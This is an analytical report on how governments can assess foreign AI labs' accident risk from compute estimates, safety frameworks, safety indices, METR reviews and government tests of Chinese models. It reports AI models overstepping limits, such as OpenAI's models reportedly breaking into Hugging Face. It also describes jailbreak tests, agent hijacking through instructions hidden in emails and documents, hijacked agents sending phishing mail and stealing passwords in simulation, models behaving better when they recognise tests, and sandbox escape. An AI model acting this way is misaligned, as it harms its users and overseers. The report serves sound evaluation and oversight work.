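| Source of chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
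| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Rented in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

Nick Corvino, in the demand-side part of ChinaTalk's study, reached the same total by a different method. He estimated that China would need at least 558,000 H100-equivalents to train its models and answer its users' requests. He then assumed that only 20 percent of all the chips China has acquired are in use at any moment, so he multiplied by five. If the true share is 10 percent, the total is 5.6 million, and if it is 30 percent, 1.9 million. The agreement between the two studies is therefore weaker support for the total than it seems, because they would have disagreed if he had assumed a modestly different share.

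### What defeats the method

Rented chips are the largest gap. The table above suggests that more than a third of the computing capacity available to Chinese companies is outside China, so images of sites in China cannot show it. The chips in a training run must communicate quickly with one another, not with engineers in Beijing, so long-distance delays are not a convincing reason to doubt, as ChinaTalk did, that Chinese companies could use this capacity for large training runs. Renting also separates owners from users in the United States, where SpaceX owns the Colossus 1 data centre but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user.

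Smuggled chips make it harder to count a country's chips and to estimate a site's compute from its power draw. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It starts with about 300,000 that appeared in indictments and news reports, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It also makes a separate estimate from the number of dealers in China and the size of their sales. The range is wide mainly because the share of smuggling that comes to light could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent. Estimating compute from power depends on which chips a site uses. Nvidia's GB200 system does about 2.3 times as much computing per watt as Huawei's CloudMatrix, according to Shilov, so a site full of smuggled GB200s would have more than twice the compute of a site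 with Huawei chips and the same power draw. A lab could also replace old chips with new ones without changing anything visible from above.

Data centres become harder to detect as they shrink, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 MW and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. One with 1,000 can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. The paper cites a computer program that recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its test images but missed all four below that size. Power records are not decisive either, because cryptocurrency mines and some factories also draw a steady load day and night.

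Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape notice if a government actively hid it. At 30 percent utilisation, a site at the top of that range could perform about 2.6 × 10^26 operations in 100 days. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over several smaller sites, which Baker and colleagues describe as a challenge for inspectors. On 3 December 2026, Epoch estimated that its own database covered only 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range from 30 to 79 percent.

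Most chips serve customers rather than train models. Corvino's minimum estimate is 431,000 H100-equivalents for serving users and 128,000 for training. An analyst who assumed that all of them were used for training would overestimate the size of a typical training run more than fourfold. However, a lab can move chips from one use to the other without construction, so the total still matters as an upper limit.

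Better methods also let a developer do more with the same number of operations. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) lists several ways to increase a model's abilities with relatively little computation. A developer can adapt an existing model, enlarge it instead of starting again, train a new one on the answers of a stronger one (distillation), or let a finished model compute for longer before it answers. A lab that downloads or steals another lab's weights can skip most of the training. The estimate therefore puts an upper limit on what a lab could train from scratch, but the lab might have more capable models.

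Small models can also cause serious harm. *Small models, big threats* (2026) calculates that the compute for a single academic biomedical experiment could generate hundreds of millions of pieces of fake content. That would be deliberate misuse, but a small model with access to important systems could also do damage by mistake.

### What compute can say about accidents

Compute helps to estimate the hazard in the formula for accident risk. It can also give early warning that the hazard is about to grow. At Horinger, workers began clearing the land in October 2023 and the first building was running about twenty months later, so foreign analysts who watched the site had well over a year to prepare.

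Analysts need to know the normal pace of growth to spot an unusual build-up. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Horinger grew at about the same rate, from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026. Its capacity doubled in the last three months of that period, but only because one more building opened. Capacity arrives a building at a time, so a jump over a few months may not be a sign of an unusual build-up, but several years' growth at twice the usual rate would be worth investigating. A sudden fall in power draw can have several causes, including an incident.

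The rest of the formula concerns safety practice, and compute provides almost no evidence about that. Two labs with identical buildings, chips and power bills could have very different accident records. Overhead photographs would not show whether anyone had tested the model for hacking skills, whether the sandbox could reach the internet, or who was reading the alerts at night.

You can't tell from the number of chips alone whether a lab is being careful. A lab that is short of chips might do less safety testing, because the tests use chips that could be training the next model. But a shortage also slows the training, which leaves more time for testing between models.

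Some proposals for international rules use compute as a measure of risk. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) call compute thresholds a "pragmatic, albeit indirect, proxy for AI risk". They argue that tests for dangerous capabilities can't detect failures nobody has thought of, whereas a count of operations is a definite number. This is a reasonable argument for limiting training compute, since a limit would reduce the hazard at every lab, careful or careless. But the limit doesn't help a government decide which of two labs below it is more likely to have an accident.

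Other experts doubt that compute predicts even the danger of a finished model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says compute has limited predictive power because it doesn't reflect how widely people use a model, and advises against relying on it alone. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls compute thresholds "an unreliable proxy for risk", but adds that compute is easy to measure and known long before any harm occurs. Those advantages make compute a good way to decide which foreign labs to examine more closely.

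IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies track foreign compute much as they track the material for nuclear bombs. They would use satellite and infrared images, supply-chain records, intercepted communications and human sources. The comparison suits IFP's aim of making sure that a country which has signed an agreement isn't hiding large data centres. It is less useful for judging accident risk, because an inspector who has accounted for all the uranium at a plant still doesn't know whether its operators follow their safety rules. IFP also wants the agencies to learn how foreign labs use their compute. Images can't show this, so the agencies would need sources inside the lab, or meters that the other country had agreed to install. Even if they learned that the chips were training a model, they would not know how closely anyone was supervising it.

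The size of a site also does not show whether its staff could halt a dangerous run. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an operator can cut the power to every chip in a data centre from a single point, so a lab with all its chips on one campus at least has the physical means. But somebody must first notice the problem and have the authority to shut down an expensive run. OpenAI, for example, reportedly failed to notice for days that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

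## Reading safety practice from publications, policies, rules and staff

An analyst can read a foreign lab's policies, test reports, research papers, job adverts and signed pledges to learn how carefully it works. Most of this material is free and legal to collect. But the lab's managers choose most of what outsiders get to read, and they want the lab to look careful even if it isn't.

The analyst should therefore estimate how likely a careful lab is to produce a given document and how likely a careless one is. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio. If the ratio is close to 1, the document is very weak evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a country where no law requires a safety framework, 30 percent of careful labs publish one and 10 percent of careless labs do. The ratio is 3. An analyst who first thought a lab equally likely to be careful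 or careless should raise the chance that it is careful to 75 percent after finding a framework. If there is no framework, the chance falls only to about 44 percent, because most careful labs haven't published one either.

### Safety frameworks

No leading Chinese company had published a safety framework in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on evidence collected up to 3 June, still found none at DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai, a Beijing developer formerly called Zhipu.

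The most detailed Chinese framework comes from two organisations that don't run the country's leading models: Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety. They released it in July 2025 as an example for companies to adopt. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that the framework has "yellow lines", where a developer should add protection and oversight, and "red lines", where it may have to restrict further development or release. A model crosses one of the red lines if it makes harmful biological agents easier to acquire and spread. The framework shows that Chinese specialists know what such a document should contain, but not that DeepSeek has an unpublished one of its own.

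All five American companies in the index have published frameworks. Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, so having a published framework no longer distinguishes careful American labs from careless ones. xAI has one but received a failing grade overall, partly because the reviewers found no procedure linking its danger thresholds to release decisions.

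A framework's contents are more useful. A framework is harder to write carelessly if it names a measurable test result, the action that result triggers and the person who can stop a release. In California, a company that ignores its own framework also risks breaking the law. The index's reviewers noted that OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, and that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, could halt a deployment over its executives' objections.

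An analyst in Beijing can also compare old and new versions of a company's safety policy to find commitments it has retreated from. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to certain limits. Nobody can make this comparison for a company that never published a pledge, so simply counting broken pledges would make such companies look misleadingly good.

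### The AI Safety Index

For its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, gathered public documents and news reports on nine companies and sent each a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then gave each company letter grades in six areas, which covered 37 indicators, using whatever weights they thought right. The institute averaged the grades, counting an A as 4.0.

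| Company | Overall score | Published framework | Answered survey | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Yes | Yes | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Yes | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Yes | Yes | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | Yes | Yes | D+ | D− |
| Z.ai (China) | 0.88 | No | Yes | F | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | 0.87 | No | No | F | C− |
| xAI | 0.65 | Yes | No | D− | F |
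| DeepSeek (China) | 0.47 | No | No | F | D− |
| Mistral (France) | 0.33 | No | No | F | F |

The four companies that did not answer the survey also received the four lowest scores. Companies with little to report may be less likely to reply, or reviewers may mark a company down when they have little to read. The institute admits that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice. Answering doesn't seem to have helped Z.ai much, since it scored only a hundredth of a point higher than Alibaba, which did not answer.

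Some indicators have little to do with accidents. One of the six areas, information sharing, includes whether a company answered the institute's own survey, reports to a G7 transparency scheme, and has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence. China is not a G7 member, so a Chinese company has an obvious reason to stay out of the G7 scheme.

The column on current harms relies more on how models and companies have behaved and less on what companies have written. It combines outside safety benchmarks with the record of incidents, privacy and military use. Z.ai and Alibaba did better here than Meta and xAI, although both Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, where the reviewers found little to assess. This is modest evidence that the Chinese companies' low overall scores exaggerate the gap. But the comparison is imperfect because Meta's grade also reflects a jury verdict about children's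 safety. And none of these measures would show whether a lab's test environment can reach the internet.

The institute also gave reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation so they wouldn't judge Chinese firms only by American disclosure habits. An analyst could use the index to find documents and notice changes between editions. Its usefulness as a measure of accident risk is further limited because it doesn't cover Moonshot, one of China's leading developers.

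### Model reports and test results

Developers often release a new model with a report, called a system card or model card, that describes the model's abilities, its limits and the tests they ran. Careful and careless labs would both report good scores, so readers learn more from whether the testers switched off the model's safety restrictions first. The three highest-ranked companies in the index report tests of this kind. None of the nine companies had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model would help a person do serious harm.

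An unflattering result is better evidence than a good one, because a lab that only wanted to look careful would probably leave it out. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, programs that screen a model's use for dangerous requests. The disclosure is evidence of candour, but also that a safeguard had failed for most of a year before anyone noticed.

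OpenAI was the only company to tell the institute how its outside testing related to internal deployment, and it said that outside testers finished only after its own staff had used the model broadly for a period. A report published on launch day may therefore describe precautions that were still incomplete when an accident was already possible.

Chinese companies have published less, but the index's reviewers praised Alibaba for disclosing how prone its models were to misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour its developers did not want. Zhang and colleagues mention a report that DeepSeek had tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills without publishing the results. If so, an analyst who took DeepSeek's silence for carelessness would have been at least partly wrong. It would still be hard to give the company much credit, because nobody outside it knows how demanding the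 tests were or what DeepSeek would have done about a bad result.

A Chinese lab may publish little about safety for reasons unrelated to how well its staff sandbox their models. Its customers may not ask for safety tests, its lawyers may fear that publishing a weakness will cause trouble with regulators, and its managers know that American officials read what it publishes.

### Research papers and their authors

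A country can produce a great deal of safety research while its main developers ignore it. Zhang and his co-authors, for instance, work at universities and on a research fellowship, and none lists a frontier developer as an affiliation. Their paper is good evidence that people at Tsinghua and Fudan universities think about dangerous-capability tests, but very weak evidence about what engineers do at DeepSeek or Moonshot.

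Concordia AI's regular surveys of AI safety in China are a convenient place to start, since they bring together papers, policies and company announcements. Before counting the papers, an analyst should sort them by where their authors work. The most useful papers come from the lab's own staff, describe a model the lab trained itself, and give enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. The analyst can then check whether the lab's next model report uses the method. A university paper on the same subject might still matter in a few years, when the students who worked on it take jobs in industry.

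The same caution applies to American labs. The index's reviewers credited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for researching extreme risks and supporting outside researchers, but found that none had an explicit strategy for controlling much more powerful systems. A company can employ excellent safety researchers and still deploy a model before they have finished evaluating it.

### Job adverts, teams and departures

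A careless lab can easily advertise for a "safety researcher", and the advert may even help it to recruit. An advert for someone to watch a test environment's alerts overnight, with the authority to stop a run, would be much stronger evidence that the lab cares about containment, because a lab that didn't care would have no reason to pay for the job. It also matters who the new employee will report to. If the advert stays up for a year, the lab may want the precaution but not yet have it.

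Z.ai and Alibaba got slightly higher marks for having dedicated safety teams, and xAI lost marks because the reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful one. But a safety team may have little power, and outsiders can rarely see how often managers follow its advice. They might learn more from its members' careers. If several people leave within a few months and don't take similar jobs elsewhere, something has probably gone wrong, but a single departure may only mean that a competitor offered more money.

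Public complaints by staff are particularly hard to compare across countries. The reviewers marked down OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba for disputes with employees. They had almost no evidence about DeepSeek and Z.ai, so some found nothing to evaluate, while others counted the lack of reported retaliation in the companies' favour. Staff may be quiet because they are content, afraid or bound by a signed agreement. According to the reviewers, Meta has actively enforced a non-disparagement agreement. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published whistleblowing policies.

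### Pledges and China's AI safety association

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Baidu and ByteDance, signed a set of safety commitments organised by a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards, and set up ways to manage vulnerabilities. Five more companies joined when the organisers updated the text in July 2025. The signatures provide almost no evidence of actual practice, because a careless company would also have signed to please the state. A refusal would have been much more informative. The promise to assess models doesn't require companies to publish the results, so DeepSeek could fulfil it and still receive an F from foreign reviewers.

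The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, is a network of existing institutions centred on Tsinghua University, rather than a regulator or testing agency. Its relationship to the government is ambiguous. Its organisers have described it in English as China's version of an AI safety institute, the kind of government body that tests frontier models in Britain and the United States. However, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that its main job was to represent China in international discussions and that it did not appear to be set up to test models itself.

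Several members run their own tests, including Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute. Some of these tests look for catastrophic risks, such as advice on making dangerous chemicals, and others for output that harms China's image. Singer and colleagues add that the quality of this work is sometimes unclear. The association is probably most useful to a foreign government as a way to meet well-connected people who take loss of control seriously, several of whom advise Chinese leaders. But the government can't tell from the association's existence which developers listen to these people.

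### What the Chinese state requires

Since August 2023, providers of generative AI that could influence public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before offering them to the public. A technical standard from April 2025 specifies what to test in 31 categories of risk. Registration is therefore more informative than a signed pledge, because it shows that the model has been through some official process.

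However, the 31 categories include political content, discrimination, unfair commercial conduct and the reliability of the service. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the rules mainly address harms from content and security rather than catastrophes. The rules also apply to services for the public, so a model used only by a lab's own engineers seems to fall outside them. Labs must register whether or not they are careful, and they don't have to show a regulator how they would stop an escaping agent.

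China has begun to plan for AI emergencies. In February 2025 the national emergency plan listed AI incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines issued that September sort incidents into ten types and four levels of severity, recommend automatic monitoring of model inputs and outputs, and describe how providers should prepare for, detect, respond to and recover from incidents. An official framework updated the same month names loss of human control and help with weapons of mass destruction as risks. Unlike the guidelines and the framework, the revised Cybersecurity Law of October 2025 is binding, but the language it adds on monitoring and assessing AI risks is very general.

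These documents help to show how the Chinese government would handle an accident it heard about. Officials would at least have categories for it and a procedure to follow. The rules also show that the state can impose detailed testing when it wants to, so if it later required tests for dangerous capabilities, regulators would mostly be applying a familiar method to a new subject.

### Translation and the *Qiushi* essay

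The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". Official titles translate it as "safety" in the AI Safety Governance Framework and as "security" in the emergency guidelines. An AI company advertising for an *anquan* engineer might need someone to contain dangerous models, keep hackers out or filter forbidden political content. A program that counts adverts by keyword would count all three as the same kind of job. The association's name also changes in translation. The Chinese name includes "research network" and puts development before safety, an order that suits the government's priorities better than the English name does.

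Hedges are just as easy to lose. On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theory journal, printed *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay on AI governance under the byline Qing Yuan. Qing writes that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion (a period when AI rapidly improves itself) AI may develop goals that humans did not expect, and risks to human survival may even appear. The journal's website repeated the passage in an extract on 27 November.

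If a translator dropped "signs of" or "may", the sentence in the party's journal would become a claim that AI has escaped or that it will threaten humanity. Quoting the sentence alone would also misrepresent the essay. The same paragraph covers faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Much of the rest of the essay is about the gap between rich and poor countries and unnamed states that impose export controls.

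The essay names no lab and describes no precaution, so it is very weak evidence that any particular Chinese developer is careful. It is better evidence of the party leadership's views, because editors at such a journal are unlikely to print a warning about human survival that the leadership considers foolish. Engineers who raise similar worries at work can now cite the essay, which also makes binding rules on loss of control of AI somewhat more likely.

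An earlier, more partisan commentary on the same subject appeared on *Qiushi*'s website in July, soon after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. In it, Zhong Yan argued that the United States lets the market lead and pays little attention to safety, and called the incident proof. One company's accident is too little evidence to judge a whole country's practice. Zhong also took the facts from OpenAI's own disclosure, so a lab that hid the same failure would have avoided this criticism.

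### What Beijing can read about American labs

A Chinese analyst starts with far more material. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires safety frameworks much as California's law does. California also requires labs to report accidents within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York requires them to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Those reports go to state officials, so Beijing would not automatically see them.

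Outside reviews can also give foreign readers an independent look at part of a lab's safety practice. In early 2026 the American companies Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a study by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. METR examined whether AI agents used inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* contains no redactions that mattered to its conclusions, except where noted.

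Reviewers can also show that a published argument is weaker than it looks. Anthropic judged in a February 2026 report that the risk from AI automating its own research was low. METR (2026) found in May that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, which METR thought had little value as a guide to the overall risk because of its sample size, wording and framing. A reader in Beijing who accepted the February report's conclusion would have been more confident than the evidence justified.

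### What METR learned at Anthropic

Anthropic's next report, in August, was 186 pages long. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns in latest AI risk report* (2026) highlighted its disclosure that the company had an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Foreign readers could therefore learn that the hazard inside Anthropic was greater than they would have judged from its public products.

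The report also discussed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Faster progress raises the hazard sooner and may leave less time to test each model. In public, Anthropic called the speed-up significant but put it below a factor of two. It was less certain in the private version, which METR read. There, its central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a figure above two plausible. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the source of these details, adds that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

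The public sentence was consistent with that figure, but it would have been equally consistent with 1.2. The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at two. Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest earlier sustained rate, and AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

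METR's main investigation lasted from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic provided scores for unreleased models, measurements from its training runs and interviews with staff. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. AP's news summary (2026) said the company was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. It left out the limit to well-specified tasks, even though nothing had to be translated.

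METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. In the results that remained public, METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave an acceleration of 1.9 times. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

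Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump and otherwise no change of pace. The lasting acceleration showed up once METR added models that Anthropic had not released. A foreign government that tracks only launches would make the same mistake, and for Chinese labs it has no equivalent of METR's data to correct it.

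*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined a different part of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing. The review was light and based only on the internal report. Still, the contrast with what Anthropic did black out elsewhere suggests that evidence about the speed of research, which a competitor could use, is harder to publish than an assessment of misbehaving models. Outsiders may find it easier to learn how a company argues that its models are safe than how quickly the hazard is growing.

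Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence. A Chinese ministry has no such power over an American company, so it would have to decide how far to trust an American nonprofit's judgement of pages the ministry cannot read.

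## Testing the models a foreign lab releases

Foreign testers can examine any model that is free to download, and the lab's managers can't control what they find the way they control what the lab publishes about its own safety. A tester with a copy of an open-weight model can make it fail thousands of times in a sandbox, using only some computer time. Nuclear analysts never had evidence quite like this. Finland could study the two Soviet reactors it bought, but it could hardly push one into a meltdown to see how it failed.

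The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has published several tests of Chinese models, one jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute. The results are good evidence of how hazardous a released model is, but much weaker evidence of how carefully the lab's staff work.

### How a government tests a foreign model

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the fullest account of the procedure. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights in June. CAISI's staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on their own cloud servers, using the settings Z.ai recommends. They also repeated two of the company's published tests to check their setup, since a mistake there can make a good model look weak. On the mathematics tests, for example, scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without a prompt Z.ai supplied.

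The testers gave the model 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, such as sabotage or getting past security software, to see how readily it would help with harm. They also tried 30 public jailbreaks (wordings meant to make a model ignore its restrictions) and reported the most effective one for each model. Another set of questions covers sensitive biology. CAISI grades those answers for compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a confident wrong answer about a pathogen can count as much as a correct one.

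In the hijacking test, the model works as an agent in a simulated office. The testers hide an attacker's instructions in an email, a calendar entry or a document and record whether the agent carries them out. They take some of the attacks from the internet and use a program to generate others tailored to the model.

ExploitBench, a test of dangerous capabilities, uses 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of the software and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can.

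Deceptive behaviour is harder to measure, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. One benchmark, MASK, compares a model's answers under pressure to lie with its answers when asked neutrally. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 contains no test of deception, though deception matters more to loss of control than most of what CAISI measured.

A model can behave differently on its developer's servers than when others run its downloaded weights. The developer can add filters that block dangerous questions and answers, give the model standing instructions, or replace it with a newer version. CAISI did not test Z.ai's hosted service and warned that results there might differ, especially for safeguards. Downloaded weights come without the company's filters, and users can alter them to stop the model from refusing requests. CAISI didn't test any altered versions, so its results show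 only how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts.

### Results for DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM

In the table below, the GPT models are OpenAI's, and Opus and Mythos are Anthropic's.

| Chinese model | Results published | American models compared | Ability | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks | Much weaker |
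| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | GPT-5, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1 | No results |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind | No results |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and others | Similar to GPT-5.2, which is six months older | Mixed |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Not named | Far behind on hacking | Did not block hacking tasks |

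The first evaluation had the starkest results on safeguards. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow an attacker's instructions. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

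GLM-5.2 did much better. None of the public hijacking attacks worked on it, and it withstood the tailored ones for longer than other open-weight models, though not for as long as the closed American ones. It refused most openly malicious hacking questions but never refused to build working attacks on ExploitBench when the testers stated no malicious purpose. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. Z.ai had published no results of its own on hacking, hijacking or refusals, so analysts who relied on its documents would have missed both the improvement and the weaknesses.

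To compare models' overall ability, CAISI scores each model's ability and each task's difficulty on one scale. The chance of success depends on the difference between the two scores, and each additional 400 points of ability multiplies the odds by ten. CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and GPT-5.5 1,260, so on a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time. DeepSeek's own choice of tests had made its model look only about two months behind, so an analyst who relied on the company's figures would have overestimated the hazard.

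The lag also varies by skill. In hacking, GLM-5.2 matched an American model only four months older. For an accident assessment, the lag in hacking matters more than the average lag, because a model needs hacking skills to break out of a well-built sandbox.

UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week after Moonshot launched the model and before the planned release of its weights. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the testers could run only a selection of hacking tests. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing on the target, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

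The two institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a job that would take a human expert around 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, against a network with no active defenders. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent. Small differences on ExploitBench also deserve caution, because GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent in this report but 21.4 percent in CAISI's own report two weeks earlier.

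### Disputes over the comparisons

The gap in safeguards depends partly on how CAISI set up the comparison. When it tested GLM-5.2's safeguards, it ran the American models with their companies' filters on and the Chinese models without any, because people who run the weights themselves get no filters. This makes the comparison useful to a business deciding which model to install. But Z.ai may also filter its hosted service, in which case the comparison exaggerates any difference in care between the labs.

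The Kimi K3 report has a different weakness. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, noted that the American models, which averaged 76.2 percent, were unnamed. Mythos Preview, the strongest model in the ExploitBench results for GLM-5.2, had scored only 57.2 percent. Without the names, readers can't repeat the comparison or tell whether it included models the public could not use.

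CAISI's methods address some of these doubts. It fixed its set of tests for DeepSeek V4 Pro in advance, so it could not pick ones the model did badly on. It also stated a rule for choosing the American model in its cost comparison, excluding any that performed significantly worse or cost significantly more per unit of text than DeepSeek's. Only GPT-5.4 mini qualified, and DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of the seven tests. The 2025 evaluation had found an American model 35 percent cheaper than DeepSeek's best; Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified it as GPT-5 mini. An agency that only wanted to make Chinese models look bad would probably have left out the later cost result.

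Mixing safety with national rivalry is harder to defend. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, introduced the DeepSeek results as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they showed that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The same evaluation covered hijacking, price, popularity and how often the models repeated Communist Party narratives. The report on Kimi K2 Thinking is a clearer case, because CAISI measured the model's political censorship in four languages but published no results on jailbreaks or hijacking. Censorship has almost no bearing on whether a model could escape from a lab, though it may matter a great deal to users.

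The White House's AI Action Plan had told CAISI to study competition and foreign influence as well as security. That political framing doesn't change the measured rates, and testers in Beijing have found a similar pattern. Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation that helped to write China's model safety framework, tests models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which summarises its first report, covering the third quarter of 2025, found that only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 for safeguards. Google's models did not, so the divide was not simply between American and Chinese labs. Honesty was a wider problem. Only four models scored above 80 on the MASK honesty benchmark, and 30 percent of the models tested scored below 50.

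Shanghai AI Laboratory also tests frontier models. Its February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), covers deception and self-replication as well as hacking. Neither organisation is a government agency, and both have a disadvantage that CAISI doesn't. Most leading American models are closed, so a tester in Beijing has to use the public version and may underestimate what the model could do if its filters failed. CAISI tested the hacking skills of American models with their outer filters off, probably with the companies' help.

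### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot announced that it had deliberately made its new open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, worse at hacking. The company said it wanted to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (quoted in AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026).

K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more post-training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's hacking skill rose steadily as this training increased. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the later practice problems. It removed both but kept ordinary coding tasks. It then tested the resulting model on recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel, allowing three attempts at each. The released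 model solved 81 percent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained with the security material and tasks left in.

Moonshot's cut to Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, doubling its failure rate. The model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which scored 33.3 percent on the same test, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The cut removed only a sixth of the roughly 57 points that the extra training would have added.

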